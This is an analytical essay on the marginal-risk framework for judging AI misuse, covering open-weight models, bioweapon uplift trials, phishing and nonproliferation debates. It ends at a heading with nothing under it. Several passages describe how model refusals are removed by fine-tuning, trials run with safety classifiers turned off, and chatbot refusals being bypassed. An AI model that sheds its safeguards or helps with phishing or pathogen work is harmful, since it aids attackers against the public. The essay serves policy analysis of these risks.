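# Kapoor and Narayanan on the marginal risk of AI misuse by lone actors

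## What is marginal risk, and how did the 2024 paper assess it?

In the debate over AI misuse, marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what already exists without it. For example, if a chatbot explains how a virus spreads, but Wikipedia explains it just as well, the chatbot hasn't made anyone more dangerous. Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents and models that misbehave on their own. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, helped make marginal risk a standard term in AI policy, first in a 2024 paper with 23 co-authors and then in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (formerly AI Snake Oil).

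The dispute is mostly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its own service, where it can watch for abuse and block accounts. Once weights are public, the developer can do neither, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove the refusals the developer built in by training a downloaded model a little further, which is called fine-tuning.

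By 2023 this had become a political question in the United States. The company Stability AI had released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022, and users soon got around its filters against pornography. In March 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers under a license, the weights leaked, and two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain. That October President Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that took on the job, opened a public consultation on February 26, 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper dated one day later, offered a method for working out how much danger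 an open release adds. ("Open foundation model" is their term for an open-weight model of the large, general-purpose kind.)

Twenty-five people signed the 2024 paper, and some of them had a professional stake in the answer. The signatories include employees of Meta and EleutherAI, which release open-weight models, and of Hugging Face, which hosts them, along with people from GitHub, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative. They wrote in their own names, not for their employers. Together they make the fairly modest claim that, for several kinds of misuse, existing research is too thin to tell how much risk open-weight models add. In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan make stronger claims that the other 23 did not sign up to: that the case for AI-assisted bioterrorism is weak, that restricting access does little against determined attackers, and that worry about lone attackers crowds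 out worry about institutions.

### The six steps

Written as a subtraction, the definition is:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline

The baseline is whatever situation the analyst compares the release with. Kapoor and colleagues mention closed models, older technologies such as web search, and "other relevant reference points". Analysts should measure the difference in risk in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

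To estimate both terms of the subtraction, Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modeling, a computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system, how, and what obstacles they would face. Spear phishing, which is fraudulent email tailored to its recipient, illustrates their six steps.

The analyst first identifies the threat: who sends the emails, what resources they have, and what the model does for them. An individual hacker and a state agency work differently, and an assessment that doesn't distinguish them will be hard to check. The second step is to describe the existing risk without open-weight models. People fell for tailored scams long before language models could write them, and the analyst needs to know roughly how often to judge what a model has added. The third step is to describe existing defenses. Email services filter incoming mail, operating systems warn about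 suspicious files, and some of these defenses work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk. This risk is low if the model duplicates what attackers could already do, or if it produces more attacks of a kind that existing defenses catch. It is high if the model makes a new kind of harm possible, or if the volume of attacks overwhelms the people who used to handle them. If the comparison is with a closed model, that model's safeguards need the same scrutiny, since users can get around its refusals with prompts too, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Kapoor and colleagues object to assuming that closed release is safe.

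The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, including by using AI themselves. The sixth and last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions about how fast models will improve, how cheap they will become to run, and how quickly attackers will adapt.

### Seven studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to assess earlier work on the dangers of open models. They picked one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it addressed each step clearly, in part, or not at all. They found six of the seven studies incomplete.

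The gaps are mostly in the fourth step. They judged that four studies gave no evidence of marginal risk: Hazell's on spear phishing, Musser's on disinformation, the malware discussion in a report by Seger and colleagues, and the biosecurity study by Gopal and colleagues. Two more, on voice-cloning scams and on sexualized fake images, gave some. Musser, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not examine whether writing was a major part of the cost. Running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs more, in which case cheaper text saves a propagandist little.

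The one complete study was by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined, traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion and models derived from it, and reviewed the available defenses and their weaknesses. They also described how AI-generated images add to the existing problem. Abusers can train a model on the likeness of a real victim, people caught with real photographs can claim that they are synthetic, and moderators and police have more material to sift through before they find a child who needs help.

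Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven studies incomplete, but they write that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, only insufficient on its own to demonstrate an increase in risk. Some of the studies never set out to compare open models with anything. The sample was also limited, since Kapoor and colleagues designed the test, chose one study for each kind of misuse, and graded the studies themselves. This is enough to show that researchers in the field did not routinely state their baselines. It does not cover everything known about phishing or pathogens in early 2024, and it does not support the conclusion that the added risk is small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the extra risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear, citing Kapoor and colleagues.

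### A case where the marginal risk was high

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to two cases and reached opposite results, so the framework does not automatically favor release. They rated the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but considerable for digitally altered intimate images made without the consent of the person shown.

The people who make these images are mostly individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target both acquaintances and celebrities. The existing risk was substantial. People had used Photoshop for this purpose for years, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot using simpler techniques had generated over 100,000 sexualized images of women. Defenses also existed, mainly against distribution. For example, a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

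Open-weight image models still added some marginal risk. Users can fine-tune one to produce sexual images of a particular person, and once the fine-tuned version is shared, people with no skill can use it. Closed developers can at least try to block such requests, whereas users can easily remove an open model's filters. Kapoor and colleagues could also cite real incidents with victims, which they could not do for vulnerability detection.

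Defense looked hard because the models run on a laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to keep them out of people's hands, and future safeguards would not help with models already downloaded. They favored action against the specially tailored models and against the distribution of the images, while conceding that encrypted and anonymous channels would make any law less effective. Despite the high marginal risk, they did not recommend restricting general-purpose image models, since withholding a technology now would not necessarily prevent the harm it adds.

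### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues list several limits of their framework. It cannot settle whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh the risks against benefits such as wider innovation and outside scrutiny, or to count what society loses when a developer holds a model back. It covers only known kinds of misuse, not dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It can show that model developers and social media platforms ought to coordinate, but it cannot make them do so. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, which they call speculative.

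Another difficulty is timing. Kapoor and Narayanan advise governments to fund research first, and to consider intervening once the uncertainty has fallen and if the marginal risk proves large enough. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published that July after 332 public comments, adopted the marginal-risk approach and concluded that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. But NTIA officials also recognized that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release. Waiting for proof is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, but a release of weights is permanent.

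Most commenters who addressed the method supported it. Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and Mozilla predictably urged NTIA to judge open models against some existing baseline, but so did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which doesn't release models.

### Risk relative to what?

The main objection to assessing marginal risk is that the answer depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. In the intimate-image case, open image models added a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, but if the baseline includes the copies of Stable Diffusion already on many laptops, one more open image model of similar quality adds almost none.

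The small differences in that comparison add up over successive releases. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1.0% before AI, and each of five successive releases raises it by 0.2 percentage points.

| Release | Yearly chance of attack | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| First | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
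| Second | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Third | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Fourth | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |

If each release is compared with the one before, a rule that forbids adding more than 0.25 points of risk would allow all five, and the risk would double. A developer whose next model would break the rule could always split the improvement across two smaller releases. If each release is instead compared with the world before AI, the same rule stops the second. Expressing each increase as a percentage of the existing risk also makes later releases look safer, since the first raises the risk by 20% and the fifth by only about 11%, though both add the same number of attacks.

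*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives names to the two columns on the right. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by holding technology at its 2023 level. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews the safety policies of leading developers, finds them inconsistent about which baseline applies, and warns that each model can appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the last one. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors'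 models.

The last of these has caused the most concern. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed the safety frameworks that thirteen organizations had published by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy then allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, it committed to pressing the US government for regulation. OpenAI reserved a similar right under tighter conditions. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change,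 and stay more protective than the rival. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if either of two models could enable the same catastrophe, neither would count as critical.

Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a sensible idea in general, but they object to using it to justify lowering safeguards to a rival's level. Doing so leaves misuse unchanged only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since attackers may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. A company would also have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when it already has trouble judging its own. They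 also object that the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. It is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut maintenance because another airline has had more crashes.

All of this differs slightly from what Kapoor and colleagues proposed. They asked what open release adds, and did not propose relaxing the safeguards on closed models. Their second and third steps also describe risks and defenses "absent open foundation models", which most naturally means a world with no open-weight models at all, rather than one that already has last month's models. On that reading, if the five releases in the table were all open-weight, they would together account for the full 1.0 points. Kapoor and colleagues add that an analyst may use other baselines, including hypothetical ones, but their sixth step requires the analyst to state the assumptions, so anyone who follows the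 steps honestly cannot switch baselines without readers noticing.

That addresses concealment but not accumulation, because Kapoor and colleagues do not say which baseline should govern a release or at what total risk releases should stop. Their baseline can rise anyway, since it may include closed models, which keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Compared with those closed models, a new open-weight model will seldom add much new capability. Most of the risk it adds comes from the loss of monitoring and safeguards.

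NTIA moved the baseline further by counting only the risk that future open models would add to that of models whose weights are already public. Its reason, which I think is hard to fault as far as it goes, was that no rule can retrieve weights that are already out. An official deciding about the fifth release in the table can prevent at most 0.2 points of risk. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute equally unsafe ones. Still, an official who decides only about the next release never decides about the full 1.0 points, and each approval makes the one after it look less harmful.

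Risk can build up across releases only if the baseline moves and the standard allows small increases. European transport regulation has a moving baseline but allows no increase. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the total cannot build up in this way. Holding AI releases to zero added risk would probably rule out a great many useful models. The alternative is to allow small increases but measure them against a fixed baseline, at least in a running total kept alongside the release-by-release comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with such a baseline, estimating the risk in each scenario without language models before adding them.

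Practice in late 2026 is somewhere in between. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend scrutinizing a release according to how the model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for models well below them. As the best closed models improve, more capable open models qualify for the lighter checks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues recognize that small increases compound, so they tell developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have shifted the threshold for release. The 2024 framework has no such step, though one could add it without changing the existing six.

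## Do AI models make a lone attacker more able to build a biological weapon?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a newsletter essay from March 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that there is only a weak case that AI makes bioterrorism easier. Their main reason is that lack of information isn't what stops people from making pathogens. The information is already easy to find online, so a chatbot that repeats it adds little. An attacker would still have to obtain raw materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory without getting infected, and spread the pathogen. Testing whether a chatbot helps people find information therefore doesn't measure how much danger it adds.

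### A study with no comparison group

The 2024 framework paper took its biosecurity example from *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 17 people, from non-experts to biology graduate students, for a hackathon at MIT. The participants pretended to be bioterrorists and spent one to three hours asking two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The standard version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while a version altered to stop refusing nearly always tried to answer. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the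 safeguards were at release.

Participants could search the web, but no group worked with the web alone, so the results can't show whether the altered model helped anyone more than a search engine would have. Kapoor and colleagues scored the study against their six steps and found this gap the most serious. They gave it full marks for identifying the threat and part marks for existing defenses, because it mentions population immunity but not controls on buying materials. They judged the other four steps missing. The study did not describe how a rogue individual might attempt bioterrorism without AI, give evidence of marginal risk, examine whether its proposed remedies (liability and insurance) would work, or state its assumptions about future models.

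Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the information is already online. They argued that a chatbot saves people the work of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to try something that looks feasible. If a chatbot tutor makes honest biologists more productive, it presumably does the same for malicious ones. The feasibility point is also a good one, but experiments of this kind can't settle it, because they instruct people to try and don't measure how many more people would try on their own. The hackathon had no comparison group, so it gives no idea of the size of either effect.

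Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that, until recently, much of the evidence for biosecurity risks from language models came from groups funded by a few organizations in effective altruism, a movement whose donors give heavily to preventing catastrophes. Open Philanthropy, one such organization, funded the work of Gopal and colleagues. The source of funding is a reason to check the methods carefully, as Kapoor and colleagues did, but it can't substitute for checking them.

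### Comparing AI with the internet

Two studies published in January 2024 supplied the missing comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND Corporation report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three spend seven weeks planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security rated the feasibility of each plan from 1 to 9. Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and plans made without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The experts considered none of the plans good enough for an effective attack.

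With just four teams on one side, the experiment could only have detected a very large effect. Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. An extra team, skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals, scored highest of all at 5.24, though its plan skipped the expert discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology to careful reading of the academic literature. One of the two models also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would not refuse, so the result is a poor guide to the open-weight releases that Kapoor and colleagues were assessing.

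OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. All of them answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. On a 10-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may be due as much to that version as to their expertise.

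OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant, but this depended on a correction. The researchers had compared the groups on many tasks and measures, which made it more likely that at least one gain would look impressive by luck, so they required stronger evidence for each. They acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if they had looked only at the total. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected to the correction. It reduces false alarms but also misses more real effects, and OpenAI noted that in a test meant as an early warning, missing a danger is probably the worse mistake.

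Kapoor and Narayanan thought the comparison with the internet made OpenAI's study much better than earlier ones that lacked it, but they objected that it still covered only a few hours of searching for information. An attacker needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment even to begin, and the study did not test whether AI helps anyone get them.

OpenAI largely agreed. Its researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected, and reasoned that because bioterrorism is still rare, the obstacle is more likely to be laboratory access and expertise than information. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Such attacks may be rare partly because few terrorists have wanted to try them.

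This evidence supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view of which steps are difficult, but it does not by itself show that AI adds little to the risk. In an invented example, a would-be attacker has a 90% chance of finding the information, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 6% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of spreading the result. If the steps are independent, the attacker succeeds about once in 1,900 tries. An AI model that makes finding the information certain raises the chance of success by only a ninth, while one that doubles the chance of completing the laboratory work doubles it.

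The harder the laboratory work is, the more room there is for AI to help. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI might help, since it has some use in almost all knowledge work. Their argument depends on that help being small, and in early 2024 there was very little evidence on whether it was.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no other teaching and no protocols.

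Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

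| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse. It did better at growing cells, and finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except finishing the DNA assembly. On that step, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones.

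Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people using AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models had looked far more capable on written tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3, the model that novices in the trial had, answered 43.8% of its questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology questions answered at a desk, but less accurate than the models alone.

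Users evidently don't get the full benefit of what a model can do. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and those who used AI more had no clear advantage at growing cells. For mid-2025 models and untrained users, then, Kapoor and Narayanan were right that a model's success at answering questions is weak evidence that someone can do the work with its help.

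### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so a few more successes on either side would have changed the ratio a lot. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it had tripled them.

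The interval for the main result supports the same point, since it runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The estimate for a typical task uses more data and gives a probability of about 85% that AI helps, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They interpret the results as meaning that the help was probably modest and is unlikely to have exceeded a factor of 2.6. That seems fair, and it rules out the more alarming forecasts for these models. But in the invented example above, a 40% increase in the success of the laboratory step would still mean 40% more successful attacks.

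The trial also didn't test part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The laboratory was already built and stocked, participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual. We therefore can't tell from the results whether AI can help someone buy materials discreetly, set up a laboratory or spread a pathogen.

### Newer models

The results may also have gone out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on day 28 of the trial, and most of the work used older models. Better models give wrong sequences and wrong reagents less often, and Hong and colleagues mention specialized biology tools that already made fewer of these mistakes by the time they published. Users are getting more practiced too. Improvements in text answers may help less, though, with the skills that participants preferred to learn from videos. Hong and colleagues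 warn against treating their numbers as a worst case.

Most of the newer evidence comes from developers and concerns plans and test scores, not laboratory work. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, for biological misuse to see how dangerous it might become. The trained version still scored below the closed model o3, and at most slightly above other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. Comparing a model with those already available is the kind of marginal-risk reasoning Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

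Anthropic tested how well biologists with PhDs could plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, and reported the results in the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Those with a model earned 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

Trained biologists are the hardest case for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Someone who has worked in a laboratory for years already has many of the skills that a novice lacks, and may also have the equipment, so better planning could help them more. Trials of novices cannot measure how much AI would help trained biologists. There are far fewer such people than novices, but Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble an influenza virus.

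Anthropic also uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to decide how strict its safeguards must be. The lower threshold concerns help with known weapons, and in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached it. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

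These decisions about precautions don't measure how many more people could build a weapon, and they come from a company judging its own products. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that developers have little reason to look hard for misuse they can't prevent. By that reasoning, a developer's admission that its model might help with known weapons deserves more weight than its assurance that another model can't help with new ones.

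### Is inexperience a barrier at all?

In October 2026 the biosecurity organization SecureBio, where several of the hackathon's organizers worked, challenged the idea that the need for laboratory skill protects anyone. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, argues that people use "tacit knowledge" (know-how that is hard to put into writing) for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, within weeks, even without supervision. Learning to carry out a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

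As evidence, Jia and colleagues cite the about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things, each year. But most of these people had teachers, classmates and a working laboratory, which someone acting alone and in secret would lack.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* takes a similar view of tacit knowledge. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and documents conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions. The Norwegian succeeded long before chatbots existed, so his case is better evidence that determined people can teach themselves than that AI enables them to succeed. The 2025 trial also showed that novices with access to a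 knowledgeable model can still fail in the lab.

The trial is a fairer test of SecureBio's claim than degree counts, because its participants had no teachers. Its results are mixed. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer, since biologists traditionally learn this from a mentor. Yet only about 7% of the same group completed all three core tasks, even though they had a stocked laboratory and could try as often as they liked. Jia and colleagues could reply that an attacker has no eight-week deadline, and that an easier route would not require all three tasks. The trial modeled only one workflow, so it can't settle the second point.

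If SecureBio is right that novices can learn basic skills from videos, the existing risk is higher than Kapoor and Narayanan's argument suggests, but AI adds less to it by teaching those skills. AI could add more by helping novices work out why an experiment has failed, which Jia and colleagues think takes years to learn. The *Virology Capabilities Test* suggests that models can already provide a good deal of information about such problems, but in the summer of 2025, most novices could not use it to complete an experiment.

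## Would restricting access to models stop determined attackers?

Kapoor and Narayanan give two reasons to doubt that controls on AI models will stop people who set out to misuse them. In March 2024 they argued that a model usually can't distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one. In May 2026 they argued that governments can't keep capable models away from attackers for long. These claims need separate tests, because access to a model could be limited to a few people even if the model can't recognize fraud.

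### Why a model can't recognize a phishing email

*AI safety is not a model property* uses phishing as its main example. Kapoor and Narayanan found in their own small tests that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's current project and ask them to click a link. An honest colleague could send the same text. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to make it refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing.

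Better safety training doesn't stop attackers whose requests are harmless on their own, because these attackers aren't tricking the model into breaking its rules. A propagandist, for example, can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

Kapoor and Narayanan allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user does with them, so models should refuse to make them. They put reproducing memorized copyrighted text in the same category. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile tradeoff.

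That correction weakens the claim in the essay's title. A refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks context, if it blocks enough harm without blocking too much legitimate use. Safety is therefore sometimes a model property in a practical sense, and developers have to decide case by case whether to intervene in the model, in the product built on it, or where the attack happens. Developers can also get some of the missing context from outside the conversation, for example by checking that a user works at a virology laboratory before letting the model answer questions about viruses. A model that carries out a whole attack, from researching the victim to stealing the files, has far more context than one that writes a single email, although an attacker can split the work across several accounts.

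For phishing, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer downstream defenses, which protect people at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They admit that such defenses place a great burden on everyone else. For example, now that anyone can fake a realistic video, we all have to find other ways to check whether a video is genuine.

They also concede that closed models have an advantage, because the developer can review an account's hundreds of queries together, perhaps after an attack has revealed their purpose. This is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people. In 2024, developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

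### The case against nonproliferation

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. The term comes from nuclear weapons, and they think the comparison shows why the policy would fail for AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

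Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The core techniques are well known, and rival states can match the best models within months. Open-weight models and paid access to closed ones keep the public at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, restrict open weights and limit even paid access. It would need further powers as models improved, and again when the next dual-use technology arrived. These powers would also concentrate control over AI. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every release or limit the movement of researchers between countries.

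Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back, and online banking now depends on encryption. The precedent is imperfect because encryption mostly protects people, while a model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

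Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience instead of nonproliferation. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand attacks, adapt and recover, whatever tools the attackers used. In cybersecurity, this means paying people who report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators test their own systems. In biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

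Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. It requires Congress, federal agencies and many private organizations to act together, while a president can simply give an AI company an order. They treat this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but it also weakens their case, because a program that Congress never funds doesn't protect a hospital.

### The case for restrictions

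Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their economic argument but worries more about the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) sets out the opposing view that AI could improve itself, which no earlier technology has done, and quickly develop dangerous abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan say he argues that AI's abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" measures, such as preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They reply that he doesn't say exactly which restrictions he has in mind.

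Surprise is a particular problem for resilience, since nobody can build defenses against an ability they haven't foreseen. Holding a model back while testers examine it would at least give some warning. Kapoor and Narayanan don't really disagree. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure and say it could give defenders more time.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer a more detailed plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, using records, tamper-evident cameras and features that reveal a chip's location. Developers would guard model weights against theft, including by their own staff, and would filter outputs, test models and verify customers. The plan combines these measures because any of them can fail, so showing that attackers can get around one doesn't refute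 it. Chips are also physical objects, which counts against the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why tracking chips would help less than it seems. She shares the fear of a catastrophic attack. She thinks tracking chips is a realistic way to limit who can train the most powerful models, because training one may take hundreds of thousands of them. But a government worried about terrorism wants to limit access to a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. If nuclear weapons had developed like this, the traces of uranium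 in ordinary soil would eventually be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

Toner therefore wants to use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", rather than try to stop the spread. Governments can lengthen this buffer by delaying open releases a little and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. They should use it to train infrastructure operators, build the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

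This is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's position, since they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The practical disagreement is over how much a few months' delay would help, which depends on what defenders have to do. A software company can fix a serious flaw in that time, but a hospital probably can't replace all of its old equipment.

### Did defenders keep the advantage?

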